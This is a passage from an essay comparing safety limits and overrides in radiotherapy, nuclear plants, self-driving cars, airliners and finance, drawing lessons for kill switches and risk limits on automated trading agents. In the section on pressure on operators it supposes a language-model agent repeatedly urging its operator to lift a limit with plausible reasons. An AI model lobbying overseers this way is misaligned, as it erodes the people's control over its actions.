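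Reading the screen more carefully would not have helped. According to an AECL technician, Malfunction 54 meant the dose was either too high or too low. The displayed dose suggested it was too low, probably because the radiation was too intense for the sensors to measure. Citigroup's trader was similarly misled by a field that showed the expected number only because a price was missing.

In November 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to replace pauses with suspends for dose-rate faults. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three, and it still had not met the regulator's request when the Tyler accidents happened. A suspend would have prevented the second shot to the first Tyler patient, but not the initial one. It might have made a larger difference in Hamilton, where the operator pressed P four times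 while the display showed no dose.

After Tyler, AECL first told clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The permanent changes included a circuit, separate from the software, that cut off the beam after one abnormally high reading. Only administrative staff could reset it. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver an overdose. AECL wanted to keep pauses for some dose-rate and beam faults, but the US Food and Drug Administration insisted on suspends instead.

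The separate circuit does the same job as a program that checks a trading agent's orders from outside the agent, but its threshold was easier to set than most trading limits. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads and no patient needs 16,000 at once, so there is a wide gap between the largest useful dose and a catastrophic one. Trading often has no such gap, because a client's real order can be as large as a costly typing error.

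### Which bypasses mattered at Chernobyl

The crew at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine deliberately bypassed some protections. In the early hours of April 26, 1986, they were running a delayed test of whether a turbine could keep powering cooling pumps as it slowed down when a power surge destroyed the reactor.

That August, Soviet experts told an international meeting that the crew had caused the accident by breaking a series of rules. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted this in their first report, INSAG-1. They revised that report in INSAG-7, published as IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after two Soviet committees produced new evidence.

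| Protection or limit | First account (1986) | Revised account (1992) | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | The crew broke the rules by blocking it | The chief engineer had authorised this, as the rules allowed | None |
| Automatic shutdown if both turbines stopped | It would have saved the reactor if the crew had not blocked it | Procedures required the crew to block it at low power | It might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
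| Automatic shutdown if water in the steam drums fell too low | The crew disabled it | The crew left it at the wrong setting, but it still worked at a lower water level | None |
| Minimum power of 700 megawatts | The crew broke a ban on running below it | No such ban existed, but there should have been one | Low power helped make the reactor unstable |
| Minimum reactivity margin | The crew broke the rule | The crew did break it | More important than the first account suggested |

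Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. The reactivity margin in the last row was roughly the amount of absorbing power still in the core, and the crew was supposed to keep it equal to at least 15 rods. With a smaller margin, steam bubbles in the cooling water tended more strongly to increase the reactor's power, which produced more steam and increased the power again.

The operators thought the margin was only meant to help them keep the power evenly distributed. They probably did not know its value during the test, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result and had become unreliable. The margin was also not connected to the automatic shutdown system. It was a written limit that triggered no block or warning, like the $2 million position limit at Knight.

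The emergency shutdown probably made the accident worse. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. As a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the reaction there. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this in 1983. The designers told other plants they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did.

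The IAEA's advisers still thought the crew had made serious mistakes. They objected most strongly to the crew's improvised decision to run the test at 200 megawatts when they could not get the power back up to the planned 700 or more. The advisers also criticised leaving the emergency cooling off during 11 hours of unplanned running at half power, although this did not affect the outcome.

After the accident, Soviet plants introduced a two-key system for bypassing emergency protection and displayed the reactivity margin in the control room. Both changes were sensible, but the display addressed the more important problem. An investigator who counted bypassed protections would have focused on the first three rows of the table and missed the main dangers. Trading firms could make the same error after a loss, because an override log records the limits people lifted but not those the firm never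 enforced or never had.

The comparison is limited because the cost of exiting a position depends partly on how other traders react, and a trading firm cannot redesign them. A reactor's designers can calculate how its rods behave and redesign them, as the Soviet designers should have done.

### Permission to depart from a licence

US nuclear plants have a rule for emergencies in which obeying a limit would be dangerous. A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and procedures. Before the 1980s, federal regulations never allowed operators to depart from these specifications.

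During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators needed to shut off tanks called accumulators to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core, but the plant's specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the situation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1982) proposed an exception, noting that plant operators were understandably reluctant to violate their licences.

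The exception is now in sections 50.54(x) and (y) of the federal nuclear regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. A plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence if all of these conditions hold:

- There is an emergency.
- The plant needs to act immediately to protect public health and safety.
- No permitted action that would protect the public adequately or equally well is immediately apparent.

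At least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had argued for senior operators because ordinary operators did not have to learn the reasons behind the specifications. The London Metal Exchange staff who suspended the nickel price bands had the same gap in their training, which had taught them to look for errors but not for squeezes.

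The NRC decided not to require its own approval because there might be no time to get it, the NRC staff on site might not be qualified to give it, and asking for it would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant. Under the proposal, the plant would telephone the NRC beforehand if possible and otherwise as soon as it could. The NRC would then review the decision and penalise the plant only if it had acted unreasonably. Because the exception was written in advance, operators would not have to work out during an emergency whether they were allowed to save the plant.

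The NRC acknowledged that its proposal gave little guidance on which situations would qualify and asked for comments on this. But the basic wording has lasted, and eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats it in a newer set of licensing rules.

The bypasses at Chernobyl would not have qualified for this exception, because the crew made them to complete a test. A trading firm could adopt a similar exception for orders needed immediately to reduce a dangerous exposure, when no order within its limits would do so. An agent's sale of a falling share at $37, blocked by an outdated price limit, might well qualify. Lifting Goldman's circuit breakers in 2013 would not, because leaving those orders blocked endangered nobody. The European exception for blocked orders is looser, because the purpose need not be to reduce risk.

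In a nuclear plant, protecting the public and keeping the plant productive are usually easy to tell apart. Trades meant to limit losses are harder to distinguish from trades meant to make a profit, because both are about money, and JPMorgan's traders could describe almost any new trade as balancing an old one. Approval by a senior trader would therefore offer less protection than approval by a senior reactor operator.

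### One second of suppressed braking

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-installed emergency braking and collision warnings, which switched off whenever the driving system Uber had added was in control.

The companies gave technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

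| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | The laser sensor detected an unknown object, which the software treated as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 mph | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The software classified her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
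| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | She became an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | The software classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

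The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path while the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake up to those limits. Otherwise, it would only slow gradually and sound an alert. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

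The delay used up most of the remaining distance. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Police estimated that it could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance would then have been:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 20.7 metres

If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to build up force, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph instead of 39. Uber's limits did not allow its software to brake that hard, but the driver or Volvo's system could have. By the time the suppression ended, less than four metres remained.

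Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a steady speed.

With both automatic protections disabled, safety depended on the operator. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again only one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had also stopped putting a second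 operator in each car and rarely reviewed recordings of the remaining operators.

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, although the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms. But Uber could have reduced the danger without relying so heavily on one person. After the crash, it made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, allowed its own software to brake hard to make a crash less severe, and brought back the second operator.

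Citigroup made a similar mistake in 2021, when it tried to remove checks from its order router because another system already performed them. In both cases, the overlap was worth keeping in case one system failed. Trading firms also have less excuse than Uber for delaying a block. Uber's software had to work out what an object was and where it was going, whereas a program that enforces a share limit only has to add up shares. It can immediately reject an order that exceeds the limit, and a person can investigate afterwards.

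### Whether stopping is safe

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that stopping a machine usually makes it safer, while a halted trading agent still holds its positions. When a radiotherapy beam shuts off, the patient can usually finish the treatment another day. A stopped car can obstruct traffic but no longer runs into anyone. Aircraft are a harder case, since they can't stop in mid-air.

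A reactor is a closer match for a trading agent. Shutting it down ends the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 7% of full power at first and less than 1% a day later, so someone has to keep cooling it. At Three Mile Island, the reactor had already shut down when a loss of cooling partly melted its core. The federal regulations in the eCFR list both shutdown and long-term cooling among the steps that may be necessary to make a damaged reactor safe.

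While a reactor's leftover heat fades with time, the uncertainty about a position's value grows. If each day's price move is independent of the last, then:

typical change after n days = value of the position × daily volatility × √n

For $10 million of shares with a daily volatility of 2%, the typical change in value is $200,000 after one day and $400,000 after four. A kill switch prevents the agent from adding to the position, but somebody still has to decide whether to keep it, hedge it or sell it. They also need a way to trade that does not depend on the stopped agent, much as a reactor's cooling has to work after a shutdown. A firm that blocks every order through every channel cannot hedge or sell the position, which strengthens the case for FIA's proposed kill-switch setting that still allows closing orders.

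Chernobyl's crew had brought their reactor into a state in which even the shutdown was dangerous. A trading firm can do something similar by building a position too large to sell, as JPMorgan did before it finally halted trading in March 2012. One way to prevent this is to cap each position according to how quickly the firm could get out of it. Suppose 2 million shares of a company change hands each day, and the firm thinks it could account for 10% of that without moving the price much. If it wants to be able to sell everything within a day, its limit is:

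2,000,000 × 10% × 1 day = 200,000 shares

The firm should set the limit lower if buyers are likely to disappear in a crisis, as sellers of nickel did in 2022. A program can check this limit before every order, whereas Chernobyl's reactivity margin took at least ten minutes to calculate.

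## Flight limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

An airliner cannot stop in mid-air while its crew diagnoses a problem, so its designers have to decide how far a pilot may push it in an emergency. The two largest manufacturers chose differently. Pilots normally cannot exceed the main flight limits on modern Airbus aircraft (hard limits), but they can on the Boeing 777 (soft limits). Airlines have flown both designs since the 1990s.

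### How the two designs work

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On older airliners, the pilot's controls move the wing and tail surfaces through cables and hydraulics. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces. These computers can check the pilot's commands against limits before carrying them out, much as a pre-trade control checks an order. Engineers call this envelope protection.

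Load is measured in g. In level flight an aircraft is at 1 g, and in a 2.5 g pull-up its wings support two and a half times its weight. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift.

*Flight Control Laws*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes the Airbus limits. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) gives the figure for load.

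| What the computers limit | Airbus value | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 2.5 g | Damage to the structure |
| Bank, or sideways tilt | 67° | Turning too steeply or rolling over |
| Pitch | 30° nose-up, 15° nose-down | Climbing or descending too steeply |
| Angle of attack | A maximum just short of a stall | Stalling |

In normal operation, a pilot cannot exceed these limits by pulling harder. Bank also has a soft limit of 33°, below the hard limit. To bank further, the pilot has to keep holding the stick over, and the aircraft rolls back to 33° when the pilot lets go. An order-size limit that warns at 5,000 shares and blocks at 10,000 has a similar structure.

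On the Boeing 777, the controls become harder to move near a limit and the pilot gets warnings, but a pilot who keeps pulling can exceed it. This is a better soft limit than Citigroup's pop-up, where one click dismissed 646 warnings, because the 777's override lasts only as long as the pilot keeps making an effort. The 777 also has a switch that disconnects its main flight computers. Evans reported that Airbus had no equivalent single switch.

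### Each side's reasons

Evans described a dispute in which Ron Rogers, an Airbus A320 pilot who evaluated aircraft for a pilots' union, wanted pilots to be able to override the flight limits. Engineers build in a 50% safety margin, so an aircraft with a 2.5 g limit should withstand about 3.75 g. Rogers argued that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to use that margin, because hitting the ground would do more damage than exceeding the limit.

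John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that the design was meant to keep aircraft out of such situations. Airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g, so few have practised flying near the limit. On an Airbus, a pilot facing a mountain can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers hold the best angle of attack, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. According to Evans, pilots lose less height this way than when they fly the manoeuvre manually.

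How much an override of the load limit would help depends on speed. Roughly:

largest load before a stall ≈ (speed ÷ stall speed in level flight)²

An aircraft with a stall speed of 155 knots must fly at about 245 knots to reach 2.5 g. At 200 knots the wing stalls at about 1.7 g, so raising the load limit would not help the pilot. Rogers's argument is stronger at higher speeds, where the wing can produce more lift than the limit allows.

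Rogers suggested a button that would raise the limit to 3 g when pressed once and 3.5 g when pressed twice, both within the safety margin. Lauber objected that the extra load could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and that there were no data to base training on. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, acknowledges that envelope protection can restrict manoeuvring, and requires that it not interfere with the manoeuvres a pilot needs in an emergency.

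### China Airlines 006: a recovery beyond the design load

Evans cites China Airlines Flight 006 as an example of a crew that survived by exceeding 2.5 g. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) only partly supports that reading.

On February 19, 1985, the aircraft's outer right engine lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot gradually turned the control wheel as far left as it could to keep the wings level. The captain, preoccupied with the engine and the falling airspeed, did not correct with the rudder. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was banking steeply to the right. It rolled almost all the way round, pointed as much as 69° nose-down, and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds.

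During the descent the load peaked at 4.8 g and later at 5.1 g. The forces broke large pieces off the tail and bent the wings slightly upwards. The captain stabilised the aircraft at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

The flight shows that an airliner can survive well over 3.75 g, at least when it has burned off much of its fuel, but not that the crew needed 5 g to recover. Both peaks in g came while the crew were disoriented in cloud and did not believe their instruments. About 50 seconds after the first peak, the airspeed was between 54 and 110 knots, well below the stall speed of 155. The crew regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and the captain could see the horizon. However, the second pull slowed the descent and may have saved height that they needed.

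A hard limit might have increased the height the aircraft needed to recover. A simple calculation, assuming a steady 450 knots, shows that levelling out from a 45° dive takes about 3,200 feet at 2.5 g and 1,250 feet at 5 g. The aircraft was at about 19,000 feet at the second peak, so a crew that knew the aircraft's orientation might well have recovered within the limit. In the same dive 2,000 feet above a mountainside, an aircraft would have room to level out at 5 g but not at 2.5 g.

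Lauber told Evans that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed, and so would never have entered the dive. This is plausible but can't be tested. The NTSB blamed the captain's failure to monitor the instruments and his over-reliance on the autopilot, and envelope protection is meant to contain such mistakes. The 747SP also had conventional controls, so its survival did not test the soft limits that Boeing later built into the 777.

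### Qantas 72: a hard limit with false data

On October 7, 2008, a hard limit pushed down the nose of a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising normally at 37,000 feet. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces this to false angle-of-attack readings.

The A330 has three units that supply the angle of attack, each with its own sensor. The true value was about 2.3°, but one unit began sending brief spikes of 50.6° and marked them as valid. For most measurements, the flight computers used the middle of the three values, so a single wrong reading had little effect. Airbus did not use this method for the angle of attack because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would be wrong even if the left sensor was correct. This problem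 had appeared on a test flight in 1991.

Airbus's computers averaged the readings from one sensor on each side and used the third sensor as a check. If either of the two readings strayed too far from the middle value of the three, the computers used the last good figure for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of readings without checking them against the third sensor, and on the Qantas flight a second spike arrived at exactly that moment.

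| Moment | Left sensor's unit | Right sensor's unit | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike | False | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds later | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |

The last figure is the average:

(50.6° + 2.3°) ÷ 2 ≈ 26°

The middle of the three readings would have been 2.3°. At 26°, the computers calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but this had no effect for about two seconds. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

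A disconnect switch would not have prevented the first pitch-down, because nobody could have diagnosed the fault and reached the switch in two seconds. A limit that gave way to extra force might have reduced it, since the captain was already pulling. An advantage of Boeing's approach is that the pilot can override the limit with the same movement that corrects the problem.

Airbus's safety analysis had considered a false pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. The engineers thought this would require two simultaneous failures, with a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. They had not identified the case of one unit producing two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

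The ATSB still thought it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed the aircraft. Airbus had restricted how far the protection could move the tail surfaces, and below 500 feet the stall protection waited two seconds before acting. This was also the only known case in over 28 million flight hours. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) reports that Airbus then changed the calculation so that false data from any one unit could not affect it.

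### How an Airbus drops its protections

Airbus flight computers enforce hard limits only while they have reliable data and equipment. They compare the three units' readings and reject any unit whose readings differ too much for more than a second. Airbus (2023) says that the full set of protections, called normal law, remains available after any single system failure. Certain combinations of failures switch the aircraft to alternate law, which lacks some protections, such as the one against a high angle of attack. Further failures switch it to direct law, which has no protections, so the control surfaces follow the stick.

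The Qantas aircraft switched to alternate law at about the time of the second pitch-down because its computers registered faults in themselves, not in the bad unit. Each computer does its calculations twice, using readings taken at slightly different times, and the spikes made the two results disagree. The captain then flew to an airport at Learmonth and landed without another pitch-down.

A larger error could have been less harmful, because the computers also switch off the stall protection if the calculated angle exceeds 30°. A spike above about 57.7° would have done this, but the calculated angle was 26°, which was high enough only to trigger the protection.

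Dropping protections has its own danger, because it tends to happen when the crew already has a problem. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, another A330. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection. The pilots then pulled it into a stall from which they never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. A hard limit may also leave pilots with less practice at staying within it themselves.

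### The 737 MAX and an override that came too late

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The 737's main controls are not fly-by-wire, but Boeing had added an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Pulling back on the control column stopped other automatic adjustments of this kind, but it did not stop MCAS.

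The pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS used, but before the first crash Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. The day before that crash, another crew flying the same aircraft met the same fault, used the switches and landed safely, but the crew that crashed did not use them.

By the second crash, Boeing had told airlines how to respond to MCAS. The crew used the switches that cut power to the tail motor, but they then had to adjust the tail by hand and could not turn the wheel at the speed they were flying. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The override stopped MCAS, but it also took away the powered control they needed to recover. Similarly, a kill switch that blocks hedging orders stops a trading agent but also takes away the orders a trader needs to reduce risk.

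Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each high reading, and never push harder than the pilot could counter with the control column. After these changes, safety depended less on the crew recognising the fault in time.

### Whether accident statistics settle the dispute

Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% on the latest generation of aircraft with envelope protection. This is good evidence that some form of protection helps, although newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways. The figure doesn't show whether hard or soft limits work better, because Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft with protection. SKYbrary's *SE040* describes an industry safety measure to include protection on new designs "using hard or soft limits".

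Even a direct comparison would probably be inconclusive, because loss-of-control accidents are rare. Suppose two groups of aircraft make the same number of flights, and the group with hard limits has two such accidents while the other has four. If the designs were equally safe, six accidents would still split at least that unevenly about 69% of the time. The airlines, routes and pilots would also differ between the groups.

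### A trading limit with a bad price

Any trading limit that uses prices can fail as the A330's protection did. Suppose an agent bought 45,000 shares at $40 and has a daily loss limit of $75,000. A risk program sells everything if the loss exceeds that limit. The program gets prices from three data feeds, which show $40.00, $40.02 and, because of a misplaced decimal point, $4.00.

| How the program combines the prices | Price | Calculated loss |
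|---|---|---|
| Average | $28.01 | About $540,000 |
| Middle value | $40.00 | None |

If the program used the average price, one typing error would make it sell $1.8 million of shares. Using the middle price avoids this, but only if the feeds are independent. If two of them copy their prices from the same source, they can outvote the correct one, like the two sensors on the right side of the A330.

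Since a mistaken block usually costs less than a mistaken sale, the program could block purchases as soon as one feed shows a breach, but sell only after a second feed confirms it. If the fall is real, waiting costs about $18,000 for each further 1% drop in this holding.

When the feeds disagree, a trading program should usually become stricter, unlike an Airbus, which drops some of its protections when its sensors disagree. An aircraft has to keep flying, so somebody must be able to control it without those protections, whereas an agent can normally stop buying. Limits on the number of shares still work without a price. The firm may need to sell during the disagreement, so a person should be able to check the price elsewhere and approve a sale of shares the agent already holds.

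The program also cannot ignore every surprising price. If bad news really takes the share from $40 to $30, a filter that rejects any move over 10% will keep using $40 and hide a loss of $450,000. Airbus let its computers use a stored angle for only 1.2 seconds, because an older figure could be dangerously out of date. A trading program could likewise keep using the last good price for a few seconds. If the feeds still disagree after that, it should block new purchases and alert a person, rather than accept the next price unchecked.

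## The arguments for and against an override

When a program blocks an order and alerts a person, that person may or may not be able to lift the block. Aircraft engineers have disagreed for decades about whether a person should have this kind of power. Economists and philosophers have studied the related question of why anyone would give up a choice they might later want. Researchers have also measured what people do when they can override a rule or a forecast.

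### Speed

An agent can do enormous damage before anyone understands what is happening, as Knight's router did. This is a good reason to block orders automatically, but it does not settle who may lift the block.

Once the agent stops buying, its position stops growing, so an operator can usually spend ten minutes looking at the orders. But time to think does not guarantee a good decision, as the JPMorgan case showed.

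Speed matters again if the operator lifts the block by mistake. At the average pace of Knight's router, five minutes of renewed trading would add:

$2.46 million × 300 seconds ≈ $740 million

An operator who lifts a block on a fast agent needs another limit in place, because there may be no time to correct the decision.

### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore him if he asks for release. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain precommitment, which means giving up an option now because one expects to misuse it later. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same problem in everyday life, including in people trying to quit smoking.

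Investors have a well-documented weakness of this kind, the disposition effect. They are quicker to sell shares that have risen than shares that have fallen. A trader who buys at $40 may decide in the morning to sell if the price drops to $38. When it does, selling means accepting a loss, and hoping for a recovery is more comfortable.

*The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2016) tested whether making a decision in advance helps. In the experiment, 72 students used play money to trade six assets over about 30 rounds. In each round, an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, but the students did not know what it was. A low price therefore suggested a low chance of rising, so selling losers was usually sensible.

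One group could only sell by hand. Another could also set prices at which the computer would sell automatically. A third group set the same kind of prices, but the computer only reminded them of their plan when an asset reached one. In the percentages, every round in which a student held shares at a gain or a loss counts as an opportunity to sell them.

| Group | Gains sold | Losses sold | Disposition effect (difference) |
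|---|---|---|---|
| Selling by hand | 14.1% | 5.9% | 8.2 points |
| Automatic selling | 14.6% | 25.2% | −10.6 points |
| Reminder only | 13.8% | 5.0% | 8.8 points |

Automatic selling made students about four times as likely to sell at a loss, while reminders had no detectable effect. The reminders resemble a soft limit that only warns, and their failure is consistent with that of Citigroup's pop-up.

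But the students who used automatic selling didn't face a hard limit. They could change their prices in every round, and after an automatic sale they could immediately buy the asset back at the same price. The experiment is better evidence that defaults are powerful, since a plan that failed when it took effort to carry out worked when it took effort to undo. A soft limit that blocks an order may therefore help much more than one that only warns, even if the operator can lift either.

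Advance decisions also help only those who make them. Of the 22 students in the automatic group whose results the researchers could compare, seven never set a price. A plan made after a loss may also reflect the bias. De Winne, Palan and Luong (2020) found in *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices* that investors holding shares at a loss were more likely to set selling prices at or above what they had paid. This is a reason to set an agent's limits before it starts trading.

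However, the person who sets a limit in the morning doesn't know the afternoon's news. The students saw only prices, so by waiting they learned little that the computer didn't have. A real operator might learn at noon that a price fell because of a typing error. Losing money may make the operator's judgement worse than it was in the morning, while new information may make it better, and a hard limit removes both effects.

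### When people expect a limit to give way

Precommitment can help even someone with perfect self-control. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a survey of the debate among economists, recounts that until 1977 discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a person with discretion could always choose to follow the rule.

This leaves out the fact that other people act on what they expect the decision-maker to do, as Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses, but the government would protect any houses built there.

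Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 families would each gain $20,000 by living on the plain. Floods would do $80,000 of damage to each house, or $8 million in total, and a flood wall costs $5 million. Once the houses are there, building the wall is the right decision. The families know this, so they build their houses, and the government spends $5 million to provide a benefit worth $2 million. If the government could not build the wall, no family would accept $80,000 of damage for a $20,000 gain, so the government would save the $5 million and no one would be flooded.

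Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model:

unemployment = its natural rate + k × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here k is a positive constant, so inflation reduces unemployment only when it takes people by surprise. A government that can choose the inflation rate each year is tempted to create a surprise. People see this coming and expect higher inflation, so the country gets higher inflation without lower unemployment. The government makes the best choice it can each year and still gets a worse result than if it had been unable to choose.

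A trader can put a risk manager in the government's position. Suppose a desk may buy at most $100 million of shares a day, and a trader promises to deliver $150 million of shares to a client tomorrow. When the limit blocks the last $50 million, the risk manager must either raise the limit or leave the firm unable to deliver. Raising it is probably the better choice, and a trader who expects this has little reason to keep promises within the limit. If the trader had known that nobody could raise the limit that day, they would have promised only $100 million.

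The argument works only if someone anticipates the override. A simple program that buys after a price fall will not trade more just because a risk manager is lenient, but the people who configure it might make it trade more if they expect leniency. A system that learns from experience could also learn that people usually release its blocked orders.

A binding limit can still have written exceptions, like the one for emergencies at US nuclear plants. Kydland and Prescott note that their argument extends to uncertain situations, where decisions depend on events people can observe. But the trader must not be able to bring about an exception, as the families on the flood plain could by building houses.

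### Pressure on the operator

Some shops keep their cash in a safe with a time lock and put up a sign saying that the staff can't open it. The sign protects the staff as well as the money, because threatening them would achieve nothing. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling made the general point that being unable to give in can be an advantage in bargaining.

An operator who can lift a limit can be pressured by anyone who wants it lifted. Traders phoned and e-mailed the London Metal Exchange to complain about rejected orders before its staff suspended the price bands. A language-model agent might itself ask the operator to lift a limit, repeatedly and with a plausible reason.

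Taking the power to override limits away from one operator may only shift the pressure to someone else. At JPMorgan, the request to raise a limit went up to the chief executive, who approved it. A senior person may find it easier to refuse a trader, but they have their own reasons to want good results and often know less about the position. Removing the operator's power also prevents them from granting requests that are justified.

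### Limits based on the past

The people who set a limit usually rely on records of past trading. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, point out that an estimate based on a record with no extreme events cannot reflect the possibility of one. In August 2007, David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation is roughly the typical size of a daily move. If returns followed a bell curve, we would not expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe, so the estimates behind that figure must have been wrong.

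This supports giving someone the power to change a limit, but not necessarily to loosen it. Khandani and Lo describe how low risk estimates also led funds to borrow more. An operator with good judgement would have tightened the limits months before the crisis.

### Selling at the worst moment: August 2007

The funds in Khandani and Lo's study used computer models to buy hundreds of shares they expected to do well and sell short others they expected to do badly. The two sides were about equal in value, so general market moves should have had little effect on the funds. Yet from August 7 to 9, 2007, several of them had the worst losses in their history, although the wider stock market rose on the first two of those days.

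Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. This pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of those they had sold short. These funds then cut their own positions, some by choice and others because they had exceeded limits set by their lenders. These cuts moved prices further against all of them. On August 10 prices largely recovered.

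To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short its best performers. For each dollar of its own money, it held four dollars of shares and was short another four. It lost 4.64% of its capital on August 7, 11.33% on August 8 and 11.43% on August 9, then gained 23.67% on August 10. The losses below apply these returns to a fund that started with $100 million and kept its positions the same size until it cut them, ignoring trading costs.

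| What the fund does | Loss from August 7 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Keeps all its positions | $3.7 million |
| Closes everything at the end of August 7 | $4.6 million |
| Halves its positions at the end of August 8 | $9.9 million |
| Closes everything at the end of August 8 | $16.0 million |
| Closes everything at the end of August 9 | $27.4 million |

If a loss limit had closed the positions on August 9, the fund would have taken a very large loss instead of a small one. An operator who lifted the limit that evening would have saved the fund almost $24 million.

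But on that evening nobody knew that prices would recover. In 1998, after Russia defaulted on some of its debt, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in a similar spiral of losses and forced sales. The fund in the table also needed lenders who would let it keep its positions after losing over a quarter of its capital. Many managers in 2007 cut their positions voluntarily, so the freedom to keep them did not help.

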